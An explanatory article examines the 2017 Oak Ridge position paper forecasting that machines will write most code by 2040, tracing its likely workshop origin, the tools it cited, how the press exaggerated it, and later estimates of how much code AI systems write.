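# The 2017 Oak Ridge prediction that machines will write most code by 2040

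## What did the Oak Ridge paper predict, and on what grounds?

In 2017 four researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre in Tennessee, predicted that computers would write most of their own code by 2040. Jay Jay Billings, Alexander McCaskey, Geoffroy Vallee and Greg Watson made the prediction in a short position paper, which presents an argument but no new experiment. Its title begins *Will humans even write code in 2040* and goes on to ask about the consequences for "extreme heterogeneity" in computing. They posted it online on 2 December and revised it on 19 December.

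In the paper, machine-generated code (MGC) means code that software writes instead of a human programmer. Extreme heterogeneity means the use of many different kinds of processor, accelerator and memory in one computing system. An accelerator is a chip that does one kind of work very fast, such as a graphics processor (GPU), which handles large batches of similar arithmetic. The authors were mainly concerned with high-performance computing (HPC), the use of supercomputers, mostly for scientific simulation and data analysis. They thought that people would struggle to program such a mixture of chips by hand, and that this difficulty might itself lead to machines writing the code.

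Billings is a scientist who builds software. His Oak Ridge National Laboratory biography lists degrees in physics and theoretical astrophysics, work on simulation tools for energy research, and several leading roles at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source programming tools. In his profile on the foundation's wiki, *Jay Jay Billings*, he jokes that he stopped counting his publications when he realised how much more code he was writing. Several of the tools that he and his co-authors cite in the paper are Eclipse projects.

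### What the claim leaves open

Billings and colleagues predict in the abstract that "machines, instead of humans, will write most of their own code by 2040". They expect this to happen as machine learning, artificial intelligence, code generation and natural language processing (software that handles ordinary human language) improve in combination. In the body of the paper, however, they weaken "will" to "might very well", which makes the forecast hard to score. If people still write 60% of all code in 2040, the prediction in the abstract will have been wrong, but "might very well" is compatible with almost any outcome. They give no probability that would show which they meant.

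The paper also relies on "programming trends" but gives no trend data. It has no figures for the share of code that machines wrote in, say, 2007 and 2017, so readers have no trend to extend to 2040 or dispute.

They also don't define "most". If a laboratory has a simulation program of one million lines, all written by hand, and adds 100,000 lines in a year, 60,000 of them written by software, then machines wrote 60% of the new code but about 5% of the whole program. Counting by running time would give another answer, because a supercomputer may spend most of its hours running a few small routines.

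The word "code" is ambiguous too. Compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions that a processor executes, have produced nearly all such instructions for decades, so on the loosest reading of MGC, the prediction had come true long before 2017. Billings and colleagues evidently mean source code, the text that programmers write and read, although some of the tools they cite are closer to compilers than to programmers. It is also unclear whose code they mean. The headline claim covers machines and humans in general, but the rest of the paper is about science, and machines could easily come to write most commercial software while physicists went on writing their own, or the reverse.

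The authors expect machines to write code "under human direction", so a person would still decide what a program is for. The headline of Computing's article, *AI will replace coders by 2040, warn academics*, goes further than that. It is less clear how much direction the authors have in mind, because the phrase covers both a scientist who types one sentence and accepts the result and an engineer who specifies every function and sends half of them back for correction.

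### Where 2040 probably came from

The authors do not derive the year from anything. The likeliest explanation is that a funding agency had set it for them.

In late 2017 the Department of Energy's office for advanced computing research invited position papers for a workshop on extreme heterogeneity. The papers were due on 1 December 2017, could be no longer than two pages, and were to address the software problems of supercomputers that would enter operation from 2025 to 2040 (call reprinted in Vetter, Brightwell and colleagues, *Extreme Heterogeneity 2018*, 2018). The prediction's date, 2040, is the last year of that period.

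Other details also suggest that Billings and colleagues wrote their paper for the workshop. They posted it one day after the deadline, and its headings follow the call's template, which began with "Key Challenges" and "Research Direction". The registered participants included Billings and David Bernholdt, an Oak Ridge colleague whom the authors thank and who helped to lead the workshop's group on software development methods. Other people writing on the theme accepted the same time frame. In *Extremely Heterogeneous Systems*, a two-page paper from Dresden apparently meant for the same workshop, Härtig, Asmussen and colleagues doubt that quantum computers will be more than a niche within "the time frame addressed by the workshop", which they put at 2025 to 2040. Nowell (2018), the programme manager in charge, repeats the dates in a slide report, *ASCR Workshop on Extreme Heterogeneity*, and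 counts 106 submissions.

This is still an inference. The organisers invited some people directly, so Billings's name on the list does not prove that they picked him for this paper, or even that he submitted it. But if the inference is right, 2040 was the planning horizon of a supercomputer programme, and the authors claimed that machines would be writing most code at some point within it. We could then infer little from the date about how fast they thought the technology was moving.

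The call may also explain the paper's tone. Two pages leave little room for data. The organisers told contributors not to describe their own research or recommend solutions, and said they would prefer unique positions with "potentially transformative research directions". They also asked whether promising methods already existed and what made progress possible now. A bold claim followed by a list of existing technologies is a sensible reply to that request, and it would be a mistake to read it as a considered estimate of a date.

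### The cup of coffee

Billings and colleagues illustrate the kind of programming they have in mind with a cooling cup of coffee. A person asks the computer about the coffee in ordinary language and leaves the details to "standard assumptions".

The calculation itself is short. Newton's law of cooling holds that an object loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings. This gives

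T(t) = T_room + (T_start − T_room) × e^(−kt)

where t is the time in minutes and k is a rate that depends on the cup. Take, for illustration, coffee at 85 °C in a room at 22 °C, with k at 0.02 per minute. After ten minutes the temperature is 22 + 63 × e^(−0.2), or about 73.6 °C. A programmer could write this in three or four lines.

Almost nothing in those lines comes from the question, however, which mentions only coffee and perhaps a time. The machine has to supply the starting temperature, the room temperature and the rate, and the answer is sensitive to them. After ten minutes the coffee is at 79.0 °C if k is 0.01 but 68.7 °C if k is 0.03. The machine also has to assume the cooling law, which treats the coffee as having one temperature throughout. The law is a poor fit for evaporation, which takes a lot of heat out of a very hot open cup and much less as the cup cools. A physicist would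 settle all this without much thought and would notice that a result of 12 °C was wrong. So the machine needs to know what physicists ordinarily assume, which is harder than turning the formula into code.

The example also shows why the authors connect MGC with hardware. The person asking about the coffee does not specify a processor. If a machine writes the program, it can write one version for an ordinary processor and another for a GPU, and the person does not need to know the difference.

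### The technologies that already existed

Billings and colleagues argue that the main ingredients of MGC were already available in 2017, in laboratories or as products. This is the best-supported step in their argument because they name real systems, although naming them doesn't establish what they did.

The most relevant is DeepCoder, a project in program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it should do. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) used five pairs of inputs and outputs as the statement, and their system searched for a program that turned each input into its output. In one example, the input is a list of twelve whole numbers, some negative, and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The program that produces this output keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order.

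Balog and colleagues first defined a tiny programming language with 34 building blocks, such as "sort", "sum" and "multiply by four". They generated large numbers of programs in it, ran them to get examples, and trained a neural network to estimate from the examples which blocks a program contained. (In the case above, outputs that are all negative and divisible by four are a strong clue.) A conventional search then tries combinations of blocks, starting with the most likely, until it finds a program that fits all five examples. On three-step programs, one search method needed 80 milliseconds per problem to solve a fifth of the test set without the network and 1.3 milliseconds with it. The gains were also large on five-step programs, which have around ten billion candidates.

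That was a real advance, but it was far from writing software. DeepCoder's language had no loops, and Balog and colleagues acknowledge that they could solve only the simplest problems on programming competition websites. They left the use of descriptions in ordinary language for future work. DeepCoder could not have handled the coffee problem because its language worked on whole numbers and had no exponential function. The user would also have had to supply five correct answers before getting a program.

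In a side experiment that looks more important now than it did then, they had a network write the whole program piece by piece, with no list of likely blocks to guide a separate search. The network kept up with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps, but they did not rule out that a better network would do more. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code, later wrote programs in roughly this way.

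The other technologies were further from general programming:

- DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning*, or PPAML, was a programme of the US military's research agency that began in 2013 and was due to end in 2017. In probabilistic programming a person writes down how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and general-purpose software works out what the data imply about them. The aim was to make machine-learning models shorter and easier to write. People would still write them.
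- AutoML, or automated machine learning, picks a learning method and its settings for a given set of data. The University of Freiburg's *Machine Learning for Automated Algorithm Design*, a course from the autumn of 2017 with the same title as the AutoML page that the authors cite, presents the general problem as one of choosing subroutines and setting parameters. The software chooses among parts that people have written.
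- DOG4DAG suggests entries for biomedical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies in which, for instance, one kind of cell is a subtype of another. In *Semi-automated ontology generation within OBO-Edit* (2010) its developers report that up to 78% of the definitions it found were valid and that it could recover up to 54% of the relations between terms. The team behind *TermGenie*, another tool for adding terms to ontologies, thought it most useful in the early stages of a project. It produces vocabulary and no programs.

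DOG4DAG is probably on the list because a machine that has to fill in standard assumptions, as in the coffee example, needs some organised knowledge of the subject, and an ontology is one way to store it. However, a vocabulary with roughly half its relations in place would be an unreliable basis for physics.

The Eclipse tools were the ones programmers used day to day. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Modeling Framework* generates Java classes and a basic editor from a data model. This saves a lot of typing, but somebody must first specify the model exactly, and the software then applies fixed rules to it. The foundation's *Eclipse Code Recommenders* learned from example code how programmers normally use a given library, and used this to improve the suggestions that appear as a programmer types. Of everything on the list, it came closest to the coding assistants of the 2020s, though it suggested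 the next method call rather than longer passages of code.

The last item on the list is standardised scientific libraries, which are collections of tested routines for common numerical jobs. They support the argument modestly, because a machine that can call a good equation solver written by people does not have to write its own.

The parts existed, but no system on the list took a request in plain language and returned a general program. The paper's case depends on the parts improving and then working together, but it mostly states this as an expectation without giving evidence for it. It does not explain how DeepCoder's search would use an ontology, for example, or what would have to change for systems that write five-step programs to write five-thousand-line ones.

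### Why they expected quick adoption

New programming languages spread slowly because programmers have to learn them and institutions with decades of working code are reluctant to rewrite it. Billings and colleagues argue that MGC would avoid this delay because a scientist who can state a problem can already use it without learning anything new.

The authors' reasoning is plausible, but they cite no figures on how quickly people adopted any comparable tool. It also fits some of their own examples poorly. PPAML set out to create new probabilistic programming languages, which are the kind of thing the authors say people are slow to adopt, and users of the Eclipse Modeling Framework must learn to write models.

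Code Recommenders is a better test, since a programmer could benefit from it just by typing. A new version came out on 6 December 2017, four days after the paper, but the project had been archived by July 2019. In *Code recommenders plugin dead?*, Schmidt (2019) asked on the project's forum what had happened. Its former lead, Marcel Bruch, replied that it had no active maintainers left and that he could not commit to keeping up with changes in Java and Eclipse. Users were still asking for its features back that September. One abandoned plug-in does not refute a forecast for 2040, but it does suggest that a tool that is "free to learn" still needs somebody to maintain it.

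In the coffee example, the person no longer has to write the program but does have to check what the machine assumed. This takes a moment for a cup of coffee, but for a climate model, where no one knows the right answer in advance, it could take longer than writing the code.

### Why they expected demand

The last step concerns hardware, and its premise is sound. Oak Ridge had proposed combining ordinary processors with GPUs in 2009, and its newest machine, Summit, added several GPUs and three types of memory to its processors. Vetter and colleagues likewise expected scientific software to become harder to write as designs diversified. Scientific programs depend on kernels, which are small, heavily used routines that specialists tune for a particular processor. A program with 50 kernels may need 100 tuned versions to run well on two kinds of chip, and 300 to run well on six. People who faced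 this problem at work had good reason to want a machine to do the tuning.

The need for machine-written code did not make it possible, and there were other ways to handle varied hardware. Härtig and colleagues start from nearly the same worry, that devices will become too numerous and varied for design by hand. They propose that programmers write in specialised languages that hide the hardware, while compilers assign each task to a suitable chip. People would still write the source code, but less of it. Billings and colleagues write cautiously in their abstract that extreme heterogeneity "may drive the creation of this technology". According to Vetter and colleagues, the markets for machine learning and artificial intelligence already had far more revenue than supercomputing and were shaping the chips it bought, so any push towards machines that write code was more likely to come from outside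 the supercomputing centres.

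## How was the prediction reported, and did specialists find it plausible?

Journalists reported the prediction within a week and made it more dramatic. The British IT publication Computing warned that programmers could be on the scrapheap by 2040. It reported that AI would by then be "capable of writing better software code faster than the best human coders".

Billings and colleagues make no such comparison. The closest passage in their paper raises only the possibility that machines could develop languages for their own use, which could let them "find optimal solution strategies or fix areas of concern far better than humans". Their evidence is that some programs already used machine learning to adjust the settings of an equation solver or the grid of points on which it works. This falls far short of outperforming the best programmers, and the paper does not discuss jobs or how fast machines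 would write code.

The replacement reading does have some basis, though. In the coffee example, one researcher asks the question and a second writes the program, and the authors ask whether the second has to be human. They write that the answer for 2040 "might very well be no". Computing turned this into a statement that the academics were "certain" of a shift to AI coders. Further down, the article reassured readers that AI would help programmers, quoting the authors as saying that people may spend more time using autocomplete than writing new lines. It left out the opening words of that sentence in the paper, "If humans do need to write some of the code", which make it much less reassuring.

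Fossbytes' *Most Software Code Will Be Written By Machines By 2040, Researchers Predict*, a report on a technology news site, stayed closer to the text but got one step of the argument backwards. Billings and colleagues say that the "final piece of this puzzle" is the standardisation of interfaces to scientific libraries, which they thought was already happening. An interface is the set of commands through which a program uses a library. If interfaces are standardised, whoever calls the library needs to know something about the scientific problem but little about the library itself. Fossbytes instead reported that machines still needed a better understanding of the problem. A blog post that reworded the article, wrfossbytes' *Software Codes will be written by Machines by 2040* (2017), kept the mistake and made it harder to follow.

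This misreads the paper, but it is a rather good criticism because the coffee question depends on that kind of understanding.

### How the claim changed as people repeated it

The claim that AI would replace programmers lasted longest. In *AI to Replace Coders*, posted on Eponymous Pickle on 9 December 2017, a blogger copied it with a credit to the news site V3.co.uk and added, "perhaps not so soon, but inevitable". *With AI Writing Code, Will AI Replace Programmers?*, an undated post by Perforce, which sells code-checking software, repeats the line about the best human developers almost word for word and attributes it to a team at Oak Ridge.

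By the 2020s, writers had also added a probability to the claim. In *Replaced By A Room Full of CodeMonkeys*, an article from February 2023, Cowan wrote that according to the laboratory there was "a good chance" that AI would replace software developers "as early as 2040". She then quoted the sentence from the abstract, which contains neither phrase. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, a blog post by the company Software Development Hub, wrote of "a high chance", and another post on the same blog, *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, also used "as early as 2040". That wording changes the forecast, since "by 2040" means 2040 or sooner and "as early as 2040" means 2040 or later. These writers also credit the laboratory with what four of its staff had argued in a short position paper.

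Several reports of the prediction pair it with a survey of 550 developers by Evans Data, a market research firm. According to Perforce, the firm asked what worried developers most about their careers, and 29% chose being replaced by AI. Cowan reports that nearly 30% believe AI will replace their job functions in the foreseeable future. Mimo, which sells coding courses, says they believe their jobs could disappear soon, and counts the Oak Ridge paper among "recent studies" in an article about generative AI. Cowan and Mimo thus present a worry as an expectation, which makes the survey appear to confirm a forecast that the Oak Ridge researchers had not made.

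### What the Department of Energy did with the idea

The authors probably wrote their paper for a workshop held online in January 2018. Vetter and colleagues do not cite it in their report on the workshop, which has 74 references. They do not appear to cite any of the other position papers either, so we can infer little about what they thought of this one.

Vetter and colleagues made programmer productivity the first of five research priorities, and asked for "intelligent, domain-aware compilers and software development tools". They mostly meant tools that fit a program to its hardware. A scientist would describe a computation without specifying which chip should do which part. Software would measure how the program ran, use machine learning to find a better arrangement, and keep the results to help with other programs. They wanted to automate as much of this as was practical, but still let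 programmers step in when the automation failed.

They did consider going further. In their findings, they call the automation of software development itself "even more ambitious" and imagine scientists formulating an algorithm and leaving the rest to a machine, which might need human help with an unfamiliar feature of a new computer. This is very close to what Billings and colleagues proposed. But the final list of priorities does not include the idea. The corresponding entry covers only research into new tools for designing and developing scientific software.

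Vetter and colleagues also give a reason to doubt quick adoption. In earlier transitions, such as the move to object-oriented programming, scientific programmers spent roughly a decade on research and experiment before committing, and then many more years converting or replacing their programs. Vetter and colleagues thought this pace would be too slow for the coming hardware. But if it held, a method that researchers began exploring in 2018 would gain acceptance in about 2028 and might still be spreading in 2040.

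In August 2020 the department held a workshop on program synthesis. None of the four Oak Ridge authors is listed as a participant. In *Report of the Workshop on Program Synthesis for Scientific Computing*, Finkel and Laguna (2021) present the workshop as a continuation of the first priority from 2018 and hope that scientific programmers' productivity will increase "by orders of magnitude".

They could point to real progress. In one successful method, the software proposes a program and a logic solver searches for an input on which the program fails. The software uses that failure to correct its next attempt, and the cycle repeats until the solver finds none. This worked well when the first attempt had nearly the right structure, but much less well when the software had to find the structure itself. Neural networks had begun to help with that search and made it practical to use ordinary language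 as part of the input. Machine learning also powered autocomplete in some programming tools, and Finkel and Laguna looked forward to versions that would complete more than a single statement.

For science, they found "some impressive successes" but only limited work overall. They gave several reasons why scientific programs are harder to specify and generate. Scientists often can't say in advance which grid resolution or solver will suit a problem, because finding out is part of the research. The code may need advanced mathematics as well as high speed. Different chips sometimes need different algorithms, and each extra version must be tested and maintained. The potential benefit was still large, because students and recent graduates with a few years' experience write a lot of scientific code.

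Few researchers seem to have discussed the 2040 prediction, and its authors do not appear to have defended or revised it in public since. We have to judge how plausible it looked by comparing it with what other specialists were saying about the same technology.

### What other specialists thought was possible

The closest counterpart is another position paper, *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018), by Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues at Intel and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They divide the problem into working out what the user wants (intention), finding a way to do it (invention), and keeping the result fast and correct as hardware and needs change (adaptation). Like the Oak Ridge authors, they argue that increasingly varied hardware makes automation necessary. They believed that a fundamental change in how people write software was already under way.

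They were much more explicit about the obstacles. They write that a person who describes a complicated task in enough detail for a machine soon finds that this is "just programming by another name". People avoid this problem with each other because they share so much background knowledge, such as the "standard assumptions" in the coffee example.

The second obstacle was size. Program synthesis usually meant searching through possible programs, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so Gottschlich and colleagues thought it difficult to get past "a dozen or so lines of code". DeepCoder's five-step programs, for example, had around ten billion candidates, a hundredfold increase per step. At that rate a ten-step program has 10^20 candidates, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Neural networks could narrow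 the search, but older synthesis methods still tended to do better than neural networks alone on programs with complicated control structure. Problems on the scale of a programming competition or a university programming course remained an open challenge.

Gottschlich and colleagues give no date. They expected the work to take a large community of researchers "years of hard work", which is consistent with 2040 but also with many other dates.

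Loaiza, Wheeler and Birdwell (2019) were more sceptical, at least about the short term. Their survey for the US Army, *A Partial Survey on AI Technologies Applicable to Automated Source Code Generation*, reviewed research published since 2010. They wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. They concluded that generating source code with AI was "not a solved problem", and that many methods had worked only in the laboratory or on small problems. They recommended conventional methods "in almost all cases" for anyone who needed industrial-scale software at the time.

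This was advice to a buyer in 2019, so it does not contradict a forecast for 2040. Loaiza and colleagues expected research to accelerate and the methods to eventually become commodities. They thought six lines of work especially deserved funding, including automatic bug repair, translation of ordinary language into code, and DeepCoder's approach of learning from inputs and outputs.

Their survey does weaken the Oak Ridge claim that the main technologies already existed. Loaiza and colleagues left out tools that generate code from a model, a group that includes the Eclipse Modeling Framework, because they work much like compilers. They quote the computer scientist David Parnas, who said in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. Without the tools that fit this description, the strongest item on the Oak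 Ridge list is DeepCoder, which wrote very short programs.

Industry analysts were also skeptical. In a December 2016 post, *Developers*, the market research firm Forrester dismissed as science fiction the idea of software that turns a plain-language business requirement into code.

### Was 2040 early or late?

The best evidence on dates comes from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' 2017 paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They received 352 responses, a 21% response rate, and each respondent saw only some of the questions.

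One question was when AI would be able to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort is a standard method for sorting a list, and a programmer can write it in about ten lines. The AI would get only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. The median answer from the 36 respondents was 8.2 years, or about 2024.

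The table compares this with some of the harder milestones in the survey. Each date is when the respondents' combined forecast reached 50%.

| What AI would be able to do | Years from 2016 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 43.4 | 2059 |
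| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 45 | 2061 |
| Fully automate every occupation | 122 | 2138 |

Grace and colleagues did not ask when machines would write most code. That should be much harder than writing quicksort, which their respondents forecast for 2024, and easier than doing every task, which they forecast for 2061. The survey therefore suggests a date between those years, and 2040 is near the middle.

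The respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than people at every task within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. If the chance rose steadily in between, it would be about 27% by 2040. Since "every task" includes programming, the respondents should have thought it at least as likely that machines would be *able* to write most code by then, and probably a good deal more likely. The survey did not cover whether people would let them.

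These estimates are rough. The last two rows of the table describe nearly the same achievement, but respondents put them 77 years apart depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations. They also expected that their own job, which involves plenty of programming, would not be automated for a long time. Median estimates for automating the work of an AI researcher ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America. Anyone who accepted those estimates would have thought 2040 very early for machines to write most code.

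On balance, 2040 was an ordinary date to predict, perhaps slightly early. Billings and colleagues were bolder about self-driving cars, which they expected to be common "in the next couple of years". They differed most from other specialists in how close they thought the technology for machine-written code already was. They thought it could be achieved by combining and improving existing tools, while Gottschlich and colleagues and Loaiza and colleagues saw basic problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

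## How much code do machines write now?

Machines now write most of the new code at a few leading technology companies. Nobody has measured the share worldwide. The best independent estimate is that AI wrote 29% of public Python code from the United States at the end of 2024, before most of today's tools existed.

### From autocomplete to coding agents

Coding tools based on large language models (LLMs) started with autocomplete. In 2021 OpenAI trained an LLM called Codex on public source code. GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their projects, used it in Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Codex predicted what a programmer would probably write next, given the start of a file or a comment in English. An LLM writes one program piece by piece, based on what people wrote in similar places, so it doesn't have to search through candidate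 programs. Gottschlich and colleagues thought that search made it hard to get past a dozen lines.

The code an LLM predicts doesn't always work, so the companies that build LLMs improved on it with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a programming task many times, software runs each attempt against tests, and the training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Code suits this method because a computer can check much of it without a human grader. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people work with coding agents, lists several projects that produce such tasks and tests automatically.

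Coding agents are LLMs that can read files, edit code, run it and correct it over many steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how they changed work at the company. Its engineers used to copy short snippets out of a chatbot, but now they hand over hours of work to Claude, the company's own family of models. In March 2024 Claude succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later it had about the same success rate on 12-hour tasks.

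Billings and colleagues were right about machine learning and natural language, and many programmers first used the technology as autocomplete. Tests still check programs against examples, as DeepCoder did. But LLMs did not need the ontologies or model-driven generators on the Oak Ridge list. Training on ordinary text taught them much of what scientists take for granted, so nobody had to write it down in a structured vocabulary.

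### What independent researchers have measured

Code is not usually labelled as human-written or AI-written, so Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of a program. Their human-written examples were mostly Python functions from 2018, before capable LLMs existed. To make the AI-written examples, they had one LLM describe each function in English and a second LLM write a new function from the description, so that both versions did much the same thing. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

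A study of more than 30 million commits (saved changes to a project) by 160,097 developers on GitHub estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. The share was around 5% in 2022, according to *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, a summary from Utrecht University, the lead author's institution.

The comparison between countries comes from the 2025 preprint, in which Daniotti and colleagues estimated a slightly higher American figure, 30.1% for December 2024. They estimated 24.3% for Germany, 23.2% for France, 21.6% for India, 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. Outside the United States they sampled 2,000 developers per country, and the Chinese figure may be misleading because many programmers there use a different site, Gitee.

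These data cover only open-source Python, and commercial code in other languages could look quite different. A bigger limitation is that the data end two months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Researchers have since tried to count agents directly from the traces they leave. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories, where projects keep their code and its history. They looked for accounts registered to an agent, signatures in the notes that accompany commits, tags added to a programmer's name, and configuration files. Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's commits. A search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits, and adding signatures raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. GitHub Copilot's configuration files were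 in 92,276 projects by December 2024, but it had left almost no marks on individual commits.

By April 2026, Khosravani and Mockus could attribute over 320,000 commits a month to agents, a count they treat as a lower bound. According to Anthropic, GitHub alone handled about a billion commits in 2025, or some 83 million a month. The attributed commits would then be less than half of one percent of the total. The two counts cover different sets of projects, but that share is so far below the 29% for Python functions that it mainly shows how much AI use leaves no trace.

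Two other measurements from 2026 are higher and have the same weakness or a different unit:

- In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers examined about 2,100 open-source repositories from organisations that work on AI. By the second quarter of 2026 they could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody can review before they enter a project. This is also a minimum.
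- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 repositories, of which between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. This is a share of projects. A project can adopt an agent and still have people write nearly all of its code.

Surveys can count AI use that leaves no trace, but they depend on people's guesses. In EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Mercer describes a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and expected 55% for 2026. They all already used AI at work, so the average for all programmers was presumably lower. In a separate survey, 200 American managers at larger companies that used AI for software were questioned, and 67% of them estimated that AI generated or substantially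 reworked between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code output.

Machines very probably write a larger share of the world's code in 2026 than they did in 2024, since the tools are much better and more people use them. Whether that share has passed half is a guess.

### What companies report

Google has given the most useful series because it has repeatedly reported the same kind of figure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). The share was 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai also said that engineers now supervise teams of agents instead of prompting an AI to complete their code.

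Microsoft has given a vaguer figure. In April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said machines wrote 20–30% of the code for some projects. *Vibe Coding*, a research review from August 2026, still gives that figure, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer one. The review also covers the payments company Stripe, whose agents produce more than 1,300 accepted pull requests a week with no human-written code. We can't turn this into a share without the total number of pull requests at Stripe.

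The highest figure comes from Anthropic. The company stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an article for the news site Infobae. Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also did not disclose how much of Claude's code went into use without human corrections.

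A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported more precisely that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code. Its leaders were already quoting 90% or more at the time, but Anthropic explains that those figures included scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise between May and September may therefore come from a change in what the company counted.

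According to the filing, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the remaining 10% would be about 4.5 times as much as an engineer contributed per day in 2024, and people are very unlikely to have been typing that much more by hand. If they were typing as much as before, Claude's share would be nearer 98%. Other software may also have produced part of the remainder, as Anthropic says was true of its May figure. The multiple for the second quarter was only eight, so either output per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months or the two multiples measure different things.

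Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, so they have an interest in reporting high numbers. Their engineers also have unusually good access to the tools and reasons to use them. Their figures show what is possible at a software company that is trying hard to use AI, but the share of machine-written code may be far lower at a bank with forty-year-old programs.

### What should count as written by a machine?

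The share also depends on the unit, as with the laboratory's million-line program earlier. If such a program gains 100,000 lines a year, 70% of them from AI, then AI has written about 6% of the whole after one year (70,000 lines out of 1,100,000). At this rate, AI will have written half the program after 25 years if nobody deletes anything. If the program instead gains 800,000 lines a year, with the same 70% from AI, this takes a little over three years. So AI can write most of a young, fast-growing program long before it has written most of an old one, even if both teams use it in the same way.

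The AI share also depends on whether a team counts temporary code. Suppose the team in the first case also has AI write 100,000 lines of scripts and experiments that it uses once and throws away. Counting them raises the AI share of its new code from 70% to 85%, although the program is the same. Code from older generators that follow fixed rules is machine-generated in the Oak Ridge sense, but Anthropic does not credit it to Claude.

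A more basic objection is that compilers were writing nearly all processor instructions long before LLMs existed. Parnas made a similar point when he described "automatic programming" as a euphemism for using a higher-level language. On this view, English is just the next such language, and a person who instructs a coding agent is still programming.

This is partly right, especially when the instructions are long and exact. But a compiler is supposed to preserve what the programmer specified, so any two correct compilers should turn the same source code into programs that give the same results, apart from details that the language leaves open. Agents given the same sentence may well produce programs that behave differently, because the sentence, like the question about the coffee, leaves most of the decisions open, and an agent that makes those decisions is doing part of a programmer's job.

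Programmers also keep, read and edit the source code that agents produce, whereas they rarely look at a compiler's output, so for now it makes sense to ask who wrote the source. If programmers come to keep only their instructions and regenerate the code as needed, Parnas's description will fit much better, and the AI share of new code will matter about as little as the share that compilers produce today.

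### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Those deadlines fell in September 2025 and March 2026.

If he meant all code, he was wrong. Google, which was surely ahead of most companies, was at about 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. If he meant Anthropic's code, he was much closer. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes him as saying in September 2025 that "70, 80, 90 percent of the code is written by Claude". His prediction was right if the true figure was at the top of that range and clearly wrong if it was at the bottom. By the stricter count of merged lines, Anthropic reported only "more than 80%" in May 2026, two months after the date by which he expected AI to write essentially all code. The September 2026 figure of over 90% came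 a year after his first deadline.

Amodei was nearly right about what the models could do, but he badly overestimated how fast other people would use them to write code. Like the Oak Ridge prediction, his forecast doesn't make clear whose code it is about.

### What people still do

Writing code is only part of the work, even at Anthropic. The company estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development in August 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Associated Press). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising. That share was up from about zero in February but still far below Claude's share of the code.

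Somebody has to decide what the software should do and explain it. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains further, and the next attempt brings a new misunderstanding. In 2018, Gottschlich and colleagues expected this kind of problem. It is getting less severe, at least at Anthropic, where Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the 76% figure is less reliable than the upward trend. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

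People also have to check the code, and Anthropic reports that this review began to hold up its work as the amount of code grew. Wang and colleagues compared agents' fixes with reference solutions to the same problems and showed that agents write longer fixes than necessary, which makes review harder. Automatic tests are of limited help when an agent writes both the program and its tests, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both. The user then has to check the tests as well.

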